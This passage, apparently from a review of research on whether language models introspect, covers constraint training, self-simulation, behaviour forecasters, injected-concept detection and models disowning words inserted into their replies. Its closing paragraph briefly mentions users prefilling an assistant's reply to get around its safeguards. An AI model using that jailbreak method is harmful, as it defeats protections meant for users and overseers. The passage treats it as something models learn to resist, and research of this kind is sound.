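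As Singh and colleagues point out, the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. Such knowledge would be a self-model, since the weights are facts about one particular system, but it would be more like knowing that one is impatient than knowing what one is about to say. Lindsey also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a model that learned to take risks only through an added steering vector could still describe the habit. This suggests that the same internal change can affect both a model's choices and its description of them.

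Training does not always have this effect. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes without these ingredients, and another by reinforcement learning that gave higher rewards for leaving out more of them. When listing what they would put in a dish, both versions left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time, compared with 4% before training. But when Agarwal asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients they would avoid, the imitation version named an average of 0.16 of the five and the reinforcement learning version 0.07, compared with 0.48 before training.

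The test may have underestimated how well the trained models could predict their own behaviour, because answering required them to write words that training had taught them not to write. They also became much worse at naming what a chef would use. The untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, compared with 36% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning. A fairer test would let the model answer without writing the banned words, for example by choosing a number from a list.

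Agarwal also found that a model's answer about what it would *use* predicted its recipes better than probes did. Over 100 new dishes, the answers were right 87.8% of the time about whether each of the five ingredients would be missing, compared with 83.8% for the best probe on the hidden states before the recipe. A predictor that ignored the dish and gave the usual outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, because some of the ingredients are rare. Heavy cream, for example, was missing from 94% of recipes.

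This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Agarwal's comparison did not include another language model, which could probably also guess that a stir-fry will contain soy sauce. The result also does not show that a model knows about a constraint it has learned. Only 19% of the recipes in this comparison left out garlic, whereas the successfully trained models left out all five ingredients from over 90% of theirs.

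### Working out the answer and then describing it

The simplest way for a model to predict something about its answer is to compute the answer first, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". They suggest that the middle layers may produce "Fuji", as they would for the original prompt, and that later layers then pick out the "u".

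Self-simulation explains much of the evidence for privileged access. The model works out what it would answer and bases its prediction on that, whereas an observer would tend to work out its own answer, which may be different. If fine-tuning changes the model's answer, its prediction changes too, without any new description of the model. So the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is evidence against stored descriptions, but not against self-simulation. The middle layers could also represent several possible answers at once, which would explain why the models could predict how often they would give each one.

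The failures also fit this explanation. The trained models could not beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their answer. A network can work out one word in a single pass before it replies, but not a whole review. Dong and colleagues also found that chat models estimate the length of their answers much less accurately than a probe can.

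Whether self-simulation counts as a self-model depends on how strictly "self-model" is defined. The simulated answer represents what the model will write, and it can include the model's own mistakes. But the model does not need to represent itself as the system being simulated. It uses the same network it would have used anyway and adds one more step. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives privileged access, but they require evidence of a separate representation *about* the model's state before calling it introspection in a strong sense.

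*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation shared by a decision and the report about it. In the mountain example, researchers could find the representation of "Fuji" in the middle layers and replace it with that of "Etna". If the model's prediction then changed from "u" to "t", and the same replacement made the model write "Etna" when given the original prompt, the model would be using the same representation to answer and to predict its answer.

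### Forecasters that learn from a model's reasoning

A model cannot simulate its own long answers, but an observer can learn to forecast them. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to read a single prompt, chain of thought and answer from a reasoning model. The forecasters then predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer again, or how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. The researchers measured the true values by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version.

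The forecaster was compared with two leading language models that read the same text without special training. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecasts and the true values for Qwen3.5-2B. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts put every case in the right order.

| Forecast by | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
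| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

The researchers also asked another reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to predict its own behaviour from its own reasoning. It did worse than the trained forecaster and both larger models. On these tasks, any advantage from having produced the reasoning was evidently too small to make up for the model's weaker general ability.

The forecaster started as a copy of the model it was forecasting, so it was not really an outsider. For OLMo, starting from random weights instead reduced the correlation from 0.723 to 0.534 for the effect of removing part of the prompt, and from 0.568 to 0.477 for repeated answers. Random weights contain no information about language, so this comparison can't show whether a copy is better than some other trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports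 that models trained to interpret another model's hidden states usually do better if they start as a copy of it. But a copy's ability to learn to read the original's representations is not evidence that the original uses them when it answers questions about itself.

The forecasts didn't always depend on the written reasoning. Removing it reduced the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316 for repeated answers, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for the effect of removing part of the prompt. In the second case, the prompt and the answer apparently contained nearly all the information the forecaster needed.

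### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's hidden states without changing its input. Lindsey, who also led the couplet study, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's hidden state. He made each vector by recording the model's hidden state when it was asked to talk about a word, then subtracting the average for other words.

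A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most effective layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

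The vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its reports of detecting an injection. When Lindsey invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%, so the reports were not just a way to mention the injected concept.

General knowledge and learned self-descriptions can't explain these successes, because the text was the same with and without the injection. Self-simulation is also a poor explanation, since there was no hypothetical answer to work out. But a model could succeed by detecting something unusual without recognising that it was in its own hidden states.

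Singh and colleagues tested this in open models by adding prompts such as "You are obsessed with X" without changing the hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but they also often classified the unusual prompts as injected thoughts. This mistake is understandable when the only other option is that nothing has happened. However, when the two models could choose between a change to the prompt, a change to their "thoughts" and no change, they still could not reliably tell the first two apart. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the three-way test, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

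The critique shows that passing the original test is not enough to establish that a model monitors itself. It does not show that Claude would fail the harder test, which outside researchers cannot run on its hidden states. Lindsey himself suggests that the mechanism may be a detector for unusual activity, and he does not claim to have shown directly that the model represents its own state as such.

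Another critique, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. Claude did name the right concept when it succeeded, but that is less surprising than detecting the injection, because steering a model towards bread tends to make it talk about bread. Other models may detect more than they report. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which smaller models showed internal signs of detecting injections.

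### Disowning a word the model did not choose

All these tests involve asking the model about an artificial disturbance. Lindsey also tested something more natural: whether models use their earlier hidden states to distinguish their own words from words someone else inserted into their responses.

The experimenter gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then supplied the reply himself, for example "bread" after an unrelated sentence, and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident. But when he added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the reply, they more often claimed they had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason.

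The vector had to match the supplied word and come before it. Adding it to the later question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, it was greatest when the vector was added just over halfway through the layers, whereas the model detected injected thoughts best when they were added about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

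Lindsey suggests that the model checks the supplied word against a stored representation of what it was going to say. That representation would be a record of an intention, at least in a limited sense, because an assistant's predictions about its next word normally determine what it says.

The vector may instead change how the model understands the sentence, so that "bread" now seems a natural response to it. When asked whether it meant the word, the model could then work out again what it would have said and arrive at "bread". The timing of the injection doesn't rule this out, because a change to the question would not affect the model's understanding of the earlier sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but it could do this even if the words' associations had changed.

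Activation patching could separate the two explanations. Researchers could take the hidden state from a conversation in which the model was about to output "bread" and copy it only into the last position before the supplied reply. The text would not change, so the model should still report the word as unintended if it works out its answer afresh, but as intended if it uses the stored state.

Even a real record of this kind would not be a planning representation. The experimenter supplied the word, so the stored state did not cause it, and the reply was a single word, so a plan had no earlier words to shape. The experiment tests what a model can later find out about its earlier prediction. This ability could also have helped with the temperature question, since a model that compared its text with its earlier predictions might have noticed many unlikely words. The GPT and Gemini models in that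 study showed no such advantage, so either they lacked the ability or they did not use it here.

It is also unclear whether the record belongs to the model or to the character it is writing. Noticing when any speaker says something unexpected is useful for predicting text, because a slip of the tongue often leads to a correction. Researchers could put the odd word in the user's message instead, plant the matching concept before it and ask the model whether the user meant to write it. If the effect were the same, the model would probably be using a general check on what speakers are likely to say. An effect specific to the assistant's replies would be better evidence of a self-model. Post-training could explain how such a self-model arose, because users sometimes write the beginning of an assistant's reply to get around its safeguards, and a model that can recognise words it did not choose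 is better able to resist them.
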